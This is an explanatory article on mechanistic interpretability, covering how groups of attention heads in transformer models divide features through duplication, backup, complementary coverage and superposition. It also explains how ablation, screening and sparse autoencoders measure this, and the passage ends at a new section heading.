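# How attention heads with similar functions divide features among themselves

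## What attention heads do and how several can share one job

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Attention heads are the parts of the model that carry information from one token position to another. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 model used in much of the research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside trained networks, often find several heads in one model that seem to do the same job. These heads may be copies of one another, one may matter only when another fails, each may cover cases that the others miss, or a piece of information may exist only in their combined output.

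To locate a behaviour in a model, researchers usually switch a head off and watch the output. If the behaviour survives, the head may be irrelevant to it, or other heads may have compensated for its loss. Telling these two cases apart takes some knowledge of what the head computes and how its output combines with that of other heads.

### Inside one head

At each token position the model has a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each attention layer and each MLP layer (a block of neurons that works on every position separately) computes a vector from the stream and adds it back. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary,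 and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. Because layers only add to the stream, a component can delete what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. A feature, meaning a property of the text that the model represents, usually corresponds to a direction in the residual stream's vector space.

A head multiplies the stream at position $i$, written $x_i$, by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It scores each position $j$ up to $i$ by taking the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ and dividing it by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax over these scores gives attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one and set how much position $i$ draws on each position $j$. For three positions with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head then takes the weighted average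 of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it always attends to something. When no available token is suitable, a head often attends mostly to a default one, such as the first token of the text. The default token's value vector is small, so the head adds little.

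In an attention head, the QK circuit (queries and keys) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (values and output matrix) determines what it writes when it attends there. The OV circuit receives only the source token and has no access to the destination position. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a head that attends back to "keep". If the head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

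Most textbooks describe a layer of heads as stacking the vectors $r^h$ of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same result in a more useful form:

$$\text{attn}(x)_i \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r_i^h \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and later layers receive only that sum. If a job requires adding two units in some direction, one head can add both, two heads can add one each, or one head can add three while another subtracts one. All three give later layers the same input and result in the same prediction error, which is what training reduces. For the same reason, the weights of a single head can be misleading. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a head may have a weight of zero for some role because another head attends to the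 same token and already fills that role.

The heads in a layer run in parallel on the same input, so losing one head can change another head's output only if the lost head is in an earlier layer.

### Induction heads

The best-studied job that several heads share is copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". More generally, it completes [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are.

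In the simplest version, two heads in different layers work together. The earlier head attends from each token to the one just before it, and so stores at the position of "sat" the information that the preceding token was "cat". The later head is the induction head. At the second "cat", its query matches the key at "sat" because of that stored information, and its OV circuit copies "sat" into the prediction.

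Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, stored knowledge of English does not help. The definition does not limit how many heads in a model can qualify, and large models form many. It was somewhat puzzling why a model would form so many.

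### Switching a head off

To measure what a head contributes, researchers need a score for the model's behaviour. A common one is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. For "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 Small averages 2.57 on prompts of this kind. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 13 times as probable as "John". Accuracy is a cruder score because it doesn't register changes in confidence that leave the answers the same. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports 99.5% accuracy for GPT-2 Small on a simple copying task, where removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing any of its answers.

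Ablation means replacing a component's output and measuring how the score changes. Three replacements are standard: zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on another, randomly chosen text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both the head's average output and its variation from input to input, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A head that writes nearly the same vector on every text will therefore look important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation.

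Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all do damage beyond removing a head's information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the head's information about the input, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may carry false information or put later layers in states that did not occur in training. To estimate deletion without spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, they found that most of the damage measured by the three methods was spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

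The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less where the effect is large. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compares the two methods on them. Ablating those five heads lowered performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%, with a spread as large as the drop.

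The sum formula also implies that an experimenter has to zero a head's vector $r^h$ before the output matrix mixes it with the others. Huang found existing code that instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's finished output, which contains contributions from every head. On GPT-2 Small, the two procedures gave almost unrelated results (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

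An ablation can reach the output by two routes, and it pays to keep them apart. The direct effect of a head is what its own output adds to the score through the unembedding. To measure it, one leaves every later component as it was and swaps the head's contribution only at the very end, as *Successor Heads* (2023) describes. The total effect is the change in the score when the head goes and everything after it is free to react. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a worked case: a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, yet ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Changes later in the network have supplied the other 0.3, which is self-repair. (Readers of that paper should know that it uses "logit difference" for the change between the intact and the ablated model, a different quantity from the one above.)

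In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts in a model with 7 billion parameters. One would expect the opposite, since losing a head should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

### Four ways of sharing a job

Suppose two heads, A and B, both seem to help with one job. At least four arrangements could explain this, and a toy case of each shows what ablation would reveal. The first three cases use the cat sentence, and the score is the logit of "sat" minus the logit of "ran". This score is 2 in the intact model and 0 with both heads removed.

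Duplicate heads do the same thing on the same inputs while the model is intact. Here A and B are both induction heads that attend to the first "sat", and each writes the same signal in favour of predicting it. The effect of removing one head depends on the later layers. If they only pass on the sum of the two signals, the score for "sat" falls by half. If a later component responds fully to either signal alone, the score doesn't change. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the first case an ADDER gate and the second an OR gate.

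In the backup arrangement, A does the job alone and B, in a later layer, adds nothing. Removing A changes the stream that B reads, so B attends to "sat" and supplies 1.5 of the missing 2. Backup heads are hard to find because removing B while A is in place changes nothing. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant head on every measurement of that head in the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Measurements can distinguish the two only after the primary heads are removed. The best-known backups are in the GPT-2 Small circuit that handles the Mary-and-John sentences.

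Many of these backup heads may not be dormant, though. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) weakened an upstream signal gradually instead of deleting it, and found that the downstream response changed linearly. In their account, the apparent backup was already pushing against the answer in proportion to the upstream signal, and ablating that signal only removes the push. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach in the GPT-2 Small circuit fit this linear pattern, and all seven opposed the answer. If B is such a head, removing it from the intact model should raise the score slightly, whereas removing an idle backup should have no effect.

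Complementary heads do the same kind of work on different inputs, features or parts of a range. For example, head A might copy when only the last token matches earlier text, and head B when a longer stretch matches. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, removing A would lower the score to 0 on the short-match half and leave it at 2 on the other half. Something similar happens in real models. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examines why models have more induction heads than they seem to need. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, and finds that some of these heads specialise in long prefixes and others in short ones.

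The last arrangement is attention superposition, in which a layer has more attention features than heads, so features are spread over several heads and each head contributes to several features. Suppose a model has only two heads, A and B, to distinguish the phrases "keep in mind", "keep at bay" and "keep under wraps". When A attends to "keep", it adds 3 to the logit of "mind", −3 to "bay" and 2 to "wraps". When B attends to "keep", it adds −3, 3 and 2 respectively. After "keep in", only A attends to "keep", so the model predicts "mind". After "keep at", only B does, so it predicts "bay". After "keep under", both do. Their contributions to "mind" and "bay" cancel, while "wraps" gets 4, so the model predicts "wraps". This prediction depends on both heads, and without B the model would complete the phrase as "keep under mind".

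The table gives the scores for these cases. The score for the superposed pair is the logit of "wraps" after "keep under" minus the higher of the two wrong words' logits. The last column is the drop in score from removing both heads minus the sum of the drops from removing each head alone, which Gong and colleagues call second-order non-additivity.

| Arrangement | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Joint drop minus single drops |
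|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate, outputs add | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate, either is enough | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup (B for A) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Complementary, average over prompts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Superposed, "keep under" only | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −6 |

Duplicate heads whose outputs add produce the same rows as complementary heads. Ablation can distinguish them only if the scores are broken down by the right type of input rather than averaged over all inputs. A positive number in the last column suggests that the heads cover for each other, but both duplicates and backups can produce one. Direct effects help distinguish these two cases, since a duplicate writes towards the answer in the intact model and a backup does not. In the superposed pair, removing one head does more harm than removing both, because nothing then cancels the remaining head's push towards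 the wrong word. The exact figures depend on the numbers chosen for the toy example, and the last column need not be negative for other superposed arrangements.

Real groups will be mixtures of the four types. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles. A head can thus be a duplicate for one job and a backup for another, so the four labels apply to a group of heads with respect to a particular job. Superposition requires both that heads have several roles and that single features are spread over several heads. It is still a hypothesis that trained language models do this on any scale.

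### The pruning studies of 2019

The idea that models have more attention heads than they need predates all of these distinctions. It goes back to two papers on pruning (permanently removing parts of a network) that appeared within weeks of each other in 2019.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zero-ablated heads by multiplying their terms in the sum over heads by 0. They tested an English-to-French translation model and BERT, a model for language-understanding tasks. In the translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed individually, and removing half of those improved the translations. Many layers needed only one head, but keeping only one head in the last layer that links the two languages lowered BLEU, the standard score for translation quality, by at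 least 13.5 points from about 36. Michel and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and about 40% of BERT's with no noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, attached a learnable gate to each head of an English-to-Russian translation model, then continued training it with a penalty for each open gate. This removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. The heads that remained longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the adjacent word or following a grammatical relation.

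Neither result shows which of the four arrangements held. Michel and colleagues described a head whose removal did no harm as "redundant given the rest of the model", and the qualification matters because the description could apply to a head in any of the four. Duplicates and backups are redundant in this sense, and so is a primary head that has a backup. A complementary head appears redundant when the test set contains few of the inputs it handles, and a head in superposition may appear redundant if the features that depend on it are rare there. Some heads may also do nothing. The sharp drop at 20% or 40% suggests that many of the heads that could be removed harmlessly one at a time could not be removed harmlessly together. The heads may have covered for one another, or losses too small to detect individually may have added up.

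The ten encoder heads that Voita and colleagues kept are even weaker evidence of how the heads originally divided their work, because the model kept training while the others were removed. They saw functions "drift" to the remaining heads, and heads that tracked adjacent words began to track grammatical relations as well. Models of the same reduced size trained from scratch did worse than the pruned models, by about half a BLEU point at the stronger levels of pruning. So a head that can be removed after training may still have been useful during it.

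We can draw a definite conclusion from the number of removable heads only if we know how many features the heads have to cover. In the mathematical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), the number of heads that can be removed without significant loss is close to $H - F$, where $H$ is the number of heads and $F$ is the number of hidden features. That leaves about one head per feature. $F$ is specified in the construction of this model, but nobody knows its value for a trained language model.

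## Finding the heads and measuring which features each one covers

Researchers can list the heads involved in a single task and estimate which features each one handles, even without a count of all the features. They have to list the heads first, because an apparent division of features among three heads means little if eight others do the same work.

### Screening every head

A screen applies the same test to every head in the model. For induction, the usual test uses random tokens in the pattern A B … A. A head's induction score is the average fraction of its attention from the second A that goes to B. The same forward passes give the scores for all heads, without any ablation, so there is little reason to test only a few likely candidates.

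*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) shows how much a partial search can miss. The test used Pythia 410M, an open model with 384 heads, and 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. A sequence counted as correct if the model's top prediction after the second A was B. The intact model got only 3.7% of the sequences right, or about 74. That is far above chance, since A and B came from a pool of nearly 10,000 tokens, but it means the reductions in the table start from a low baseline.

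| How the heads were chosen | Heads removed | Accuracy left | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most varied output | 6 | 2.1% | 43% |
| Induction is the strongest or second-strongest attention pattern | 3 | 0.85% | 77% |
| Induction selectivity of at least 100 | 8 | 0.10% | 97% |
| Induction selectivity of at least 50 | 11 | 0% | 100% |

Heads can be ranked by how varied their output is, measured as the number of directions it spans across the test sequences, added up over the course of training. A head that always writes the same vector comes last. This ranking does not take induction into account, and most of the top six heads attended to the current or previous token. Three heads selected by attention pattern did better than these six. Only the full screen, which scored all 384 heads for induction, accounted for the whole effect.

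Selectivity is the attention on B divided by the attention on an average other token. A head with a selectivity of 50 puts about a sixth of its attention on one token out of 256. (The formula in the paper has an even spread of attention as the baseline. That would cap the ratio at about 255, and some of the reported values run to tens of thousands, so the baseline was presumably the head's actual attention to other tokens.)

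Only three of the eleven heads were among the top 30 for varied output, so a search limited to those 30 would have missed the other eight. Giving each head only one label can also miss relevant heads. Head 11.14 (layer 11, head 14, counting from zero) has a selectivity of 287 for the first token of the text and 124 for induction, so it would be labeled "first token" and left off the induction list, even though removing this head alone halved induction accuracy.

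The selectivity threshold of 50 doesn't transfer directly to other models. In OLMo 1B, two heads with selectivities above 100 accounted for about 95% of induction accuracy. In Pythia 1B, Xu had to lower the threshold to 10, which included eleven heads, before accuracy reached zero. Lowering the threshold in steps until accuracy stops falling is safer.

The result also needs a control, usually removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. The control should be repeated with several random sets of heads, because the effect can vary widely between sets. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while removing eight other sets gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.3%.

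Even if removing the listed heads reduces induction accuracy to zero, that does not show that they perform induction themselves. Removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B also reduced accuracy to zero, although none of them was on the induction list, because induction heads find B using information that previous-token heads have stored there. Ablation identifies heads that induction depends on, and attention scores help to sort them by role.

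A screen also misses any head that does the job in a way the test does not measure. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) suspected that tests with random tokens miss a second kind of copying. Many words consist of several tokens ("waxwing" is "w", "ax" and "wing"), and a head might copy the whole word at once.

To find heads that copy whole names, researchers built prompts with a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token name, then the same sequence followed by the name's first token. They also made a corrupted version with a different first half, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the clean prompt, at the position just before the name reappears, and inserted it while the model processed the corrupted prompt. If this raised the probability of the name's second token, two positions later, the head was probably carrying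 the whole name. To find heads that copy single tokens, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the token immediately after that position.

In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the top whole-word heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Ablating the top single-token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense tokens, but translation still worked. With 32 single-token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

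The model could still copy lists of ordinary English words after either set of heads was ablated, because either kind of head can do it. Neither set would have seemed to matter if this had been the only task tested. Screening only with random tokens would have found the verbatim copiers but missed the heads that copy meanings.

### Why similar attention maps or weights are not enough

Two heads with the same attention map can do opposite things, because the map shows only what the QK circuit does. Similar maps are therefore not enough reason to group heads on the list together. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe an example in GPT-2 Small. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 attend to names earlier in the text and make the model more likely to repeat them. Head 10.7 also attends to earlier tokens but makes the model less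 likely to repeat them.

Attention weights can also be large on a default token, from which the head copies almost nothing. Feucht and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector before comparing heads. Even with this correction, attention matched effect only loosely. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the next token correlated at 0.63 with the single-token copying score, and attention to the end of a word correlated at 0.44 with the whole-word score.

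Some attention patterns have no visible effect. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares heads with human brain responses to sequences of seven symbols. Among the heads of Llama-3.1-70B that best matched the brain data, it identifies one group that attends to repeated symbols and another that attends to the symbol that occurs only once. Removing heads in order of their similarity to the repetition profile did more damage than removing random heads. Removing them in order of their similarity to the single-occurrence profile did at most 0.3 points more damage than random removal, and over most of the range it did less.

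Comparing weights has the reverse problem, because heads with very different matrices can behave identically. The score that a head gives to position $j$ from position $i$ is, before scaling,

$$q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

Suppose a second head has the matrices $RW_Q$ and $RW_K$, where $R$ is a rotation. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, its score is

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top R^\top R\, W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

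which is the same number for every pair of tokens. For example, the query (3, 1) and the key (2, 4) have a dot product of 10. A quarter turn changes them to (−1, 3) and (−4, 2), and the dot product is still 4 + 6 = 10. But the old and new queries are at right angles, so anyone comparing the two heads' queries would find no similarity at all. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, therefore recommend comparing the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, from which the rotation has dropped out. The same reasoning applies to the OV circuit and the product $W_O W_V$.

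Most recent models complicate this comparison. They use rotary position encoding, which turns queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the score contains an extra rotation for the distance between the two tokens:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j} W_K\, x_j$$

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out which weight changes leave such a layer's output the same. Without rotary encoding, any invertible matrix can replace the rotation in the example, as long as the key matrix gets the matching inverse. With rotary encoding, only changes that rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately still cancel out. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict the changes allowed to the value and output matrices. In a rotary model, the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ therefore describes only the score at distance zero, and two heads with the same product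 can attend differently at every other distance.

Some similarity between heads' weights is by design. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, as Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *HydraHead*. They also found that only a few heads in each layer contributed much to the right answer when a model had to retrieve a fact from a long text.

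Even the right comparison of weights cannot establish that heads do the same job. In BERT-base, Cordonnier and colleagues found that about a third of the available dimensions captured nearly all of the combined query-key products of a layer's 12 heads, although individual heads were less compressible. The heads read largely the same directions of the residual stream, but each may weight those directions differently and so attend to different tokens. The query-key products also do not describe what the heads write. Establishing what a head covers therefore requires examining its output on real text.

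### Dividing a feature among heads

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to do this for a whole layer at once. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each attention layer of GPT-2 Small. Its input is the head vectors $r^1$ to $r^{12}$ at one position, joined end to end before the output matrix mixes them. That makes 12 blocks of 64 numbers, or 768 in all. The autoencoder approximates this long vector $r$ as a constant plus a few features:

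$$r \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The activation $f_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present, and is zero for most features. In layer 5, about 20 features are active at a time. The decoder vector $d_i$ is fixed and has the same 12 blocks as $r$. When feature $i$ is active, it accounts for the piece $f_i\, d_{i,k}$ of head $k$'s output, where $d_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th block. The length of that piece is $f_i \lVert d_{i,k} \rVert$. Dividing by the total for all heads removes the activation and leaves the head's share of the feature:

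$$s_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

The share comes from the weights of the autoencoder alone, so it is the same for every text. To find out how much each head contributed on a particular token, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution, which works with the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that computes the activations. Leaving out constants, the encoder multiplies $r$ by a weight vector $w_i$, which again has one block per head:

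$$f_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_{i,k} \cdot r^k\Big)$$

Each term of the sum is one head's contribution. The following table works through a made-up layer of three heads with two numbers each.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder block | (3, 4) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Length of block | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the feature | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Encoder block | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
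| Head output on token 1 | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Contribution on token 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Head output on token 2 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 4) | (0.2, 0) |
| Contribution on token 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The feature's activation is 4.5 on token 1 and 2.5 on token 2. Judged by its share, the feature belongs mainly to head A, and head A does supply it on token 1. On token 2, however, head B supplies 80% of the activation. If token 2 is typical of some kind of text, head B covers the feature in that text, which the share doesn't show. Direct feature attribution also has a sign, so it shows that head C lowers the feature's activation on token 1.

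The share may also differ from a head's actual contribution to the stream, because it is calculated from lengths measured before the output matrix, which may shrink one head's block more than another's. And if two heads' blocks point in opposite directions in the stream, both heads get a share of the feature even though together they add little to it.

Still, the share identifies the right features when one head dominates. In the two-layer model GELU-2L, Kissane and colleagues took the 586 features in which the induction head 1.6 had a share of at least 60%. They checked whether each feature was active where induction predicted its token and inactive at the token's first appearance. 450 features passed, compared with three of the 500 control features in which head 1.6 had a share below 10%.

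Direct feature attribution agreed with the share in the one case examined closely, a feature that means roughly "the next token is 'board', by induction". Head 1.6 accounted for 94% of the variation in the feature's activation. With the attention weights held fixed, a head's output is a sum over source tokens, so the same method can trace a contribution back to the text. Most of the contributions came from earlier appearances of "board".

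This example also shows why the number of features is a poor measure of how much a head does. Copying by induction is arguably one operation, but an autoencoder splits it into a separate feature for each token the head can copy, so a head with 500 such features does not perform 500 different operations. Researchers have to group the features into families before comparing coverage, which requires human judgement.

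### Long and short prefixes in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Because they also pass the same screen, they are natural candidates for duplicates. Kissane and colleagues listed, for each head, the ten features in which it had the largest share. Those of head 5.1 tended to become active only when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text, as in "A B C … A B". This suggested that head 5.1 specialises in long prefixes, where the prefix is the run of matching tokens before the one to copy.

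They then tested the idea without the autoencoder. On sequences of repeated random tokens, they varied the length of the prefix and measured each head's induction score. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with a prefix of one token and above 0.7 with longer ones. Head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with one token and slightly higher with longer prefixes.

The next test used real passages in which a long prefix repeats, with one token replaced so that only the last token of the prefix still matched. For example, changing one "the" in "the red fox … the red" leaves only "red" to match. The token to be copied and its position stayed the same. Head 5.1's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

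Two more measurements supported this. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct token's logit rose steeply as the prefix grew, while head 5.5's stayed about level. In a random sample of ordinary text, when each head attended strongly to a token, head 5.1 was mostly completing long prefixes and head 5.5 was mostly completing one-token prefixes.

The corruption test is the most convincing of these because it changes only one token in natural text. Together, the tests are strong evidence that the two heads aren't simply duplicates. The heads don't divide the inputs cleanly either, since only head 5.5 attends to the right token after a short prefix, but both do after a long one.

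The two heads may therefore still act as duplicates on long prefixes. None of these tests removed a head, so they don't show whether the model needs both heads there or only one. Finding out would require ablating each head alone and both together, and reporting the results separately for each prefix length. The prefix tests also left out the model's induction heads in later layers, such as 6.9 and 7.10.

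An earlier experiment found long-prefix induction without any such division. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) studied a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, whose induction heads are 1.5 and 1.6. Path patching keeps the original input on a chosen set of routes through the network and feeds all the other routes tokens from an unrelated text. If the chosen routes produce the behaviour, the model's loss (its prediction error) on each token should not change.

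The simplest account of induction, in which the heads match a single preceding token, explained 28.2% of the two heads' effect on the loss. Adding routes on which first-layer heads pass along the current token brought this to 48.6%. Letting the match cover the last three tokens brought it to 55.2%, and three was the shortest window that worked well. First-layer head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens at once, which would give the induction heads the information needed for a longer match.

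Kissane and colleagues note the contrast with their own result, but the experiments are not quite comparable. Path patching opened the same routes into both heads, so it would not have shown if one relied more on long matches than the other. There is also little reason to expect a model with 16 heads to share work among them as one with 144 does. A given pair of induction heads may therefore not divide the work by prefix length.

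### Heads with several jobs

Nearly half of the effect in the two-layer model was still unexplained, partly because head 1.5 does more than induction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for tokens on which their account failed and found many words that had simply occurred before, such as names. They proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning it raises the probability of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever comes before them. Adding the routes needed for parroting raised the explained proportion to 73.5%. So two heads that share a function may differ in what else they do.

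Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads are polysemantic. They read through the ten features with the largest shares for each head, and all ten were closely related for only 14 heads. They used ablation to confirm that head 10.2 is polysemantic. Some of its features copy digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8"), and others predict the random-looking characters in shortened Twitter links. On test sets for each task, removing head 10.2 hurt the model more than removing any other head in its layer.

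The 90% figure depends on how broadly one draws the categories. All ten features of head 5.10 track what the text is about, but the annotator counted the head as polysemantic because the topics were unrelated. Under a broader category, it could count as having a single role, tracking context. Examining only ten features could also undercount polysemantic heads, since a head that looks uniform in its top ten may have other roles further down the list.

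*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later extended this picture to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used an Anthropic tool of the same name, which is for examining what a head does over a large sample of ordinary text, and found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers mostly copy literally, while many in the middle layers match something looser than the token itself.

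One head, for example, matches rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and so predicts a line break after "gleam". To see what it was matching, Luger and colleagues split the attention score into pairs of features. If the stream at the two positions is approximately $\sum_a f_a u_a$ and $\sum_b g_b v_b$, where $u_a$ and $v_b$ are feature directions, the score becomes

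$$\sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; u_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_b$$

and each term belongs to one feature on the query side and one on the key side. The largest term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. A literal induction head would have the current token on one side and "comes after that token" on the other. The output side was no different from literal induction: the head copied the line break it attended to.

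Other heads match a word with its translation or antonym, the first item of one list with the first item of another, or one kinship term with another ("aunt" with "uncle"). This partly explains why large models have so many induction heads. The heads copy in the same way, but their QK circuits complement each other by matching different relationships. They score low on a standard induction test because it counts only literal repeats. However, the evidence comes from individual cases, and nobody has yet estimated how many of the model's induction heads are of this kind or how much their coverage overlaps.

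Earlier research had identified another head as one of several that measure the width of a line of text. In ordinary text, this head has three behaviours. It attends from one line break to the previous one, which was already known. In years, which span two tokens, it attends from the second token to the first (from "776" to "1" in 1776). In long words, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret".

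Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for these cases and projected them onto the few directions in which they varied most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three projections. The team took this as fairly strong evidence that the head performs three unrelated functions.

An attention head can perform several unrelated functions without superposition because its output has many dimensions. It can write the results in different directions, and later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. A single neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons' outputs to distinguish its meanings.

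### How a narrow dataset misleads

Anyone studying only line breaks would have described the line-width head's role in them correctly but missed two thirds of its known behaviours. Because of such omissions, a head may look dedicated to its group's job when that job is only a small part of what it does. Removing the head will then also damage behaviours that the experimenter isn't measuring.

A narrow dataset can also make a head with a broad function look specialised. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had identified a head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which this head was most active. In sentiment classification, dialogue and elsewhere, the head attended to whatever content the model had marked as relevant and copied it. Its activations formed one continuous cloud without clusters.

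The features that marked content as relevant were nearly unrelated in the stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues lean towards thinking that this head has a single general function, though they have checked only a handful of examples and cannot yet describe the function precisely enough to test it. If they are right, a multiple-choice dataset would put the head in the wrong group.

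Random-token tests are also biased because they contain nothing to match except the tokens themselves, so they cannot reveal a head that matches rhymes, translations or whole words. Similarly, a test set with only long prefixes would make heads 5.1 and 5.5 look like duplicates, and one with only short prefixes would make head 5.1 look inactive.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that the dataset is part of any claim about where a behaviour is located, and their results support this. Their account of head 1.5 as a long-prefix induction head left about 24% of the head's effect unexplained on text where induction helps, but 54% on text where repeating an earlier token helps for any reason.

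Broad data alone isn't enough to determine a head's role either. In ordinary text, each behaviour is rare and mixed with others, and the token a head attends to may matter only because of what an earlier head wrote there. Luger and colleagues ran into both problems when studying a head that attends between places and people. They guessed that it picks out the item that does not belong, and wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country when one of them is in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city.

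The head's weights are consistent with this result. Its query for a country pointed away from its keys for that country's own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and was unrelated to its keys for cities elsewhere (0.01). But in ordinary text, many of the examples that activated the head most did not fit the pattern. Some mentioned no places, and others mentioned only places from the same region. The constructed sentences therefore isolated a real mechanism, but one that explains only part of what the head does, even with places.

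## How heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku split a range of character counts

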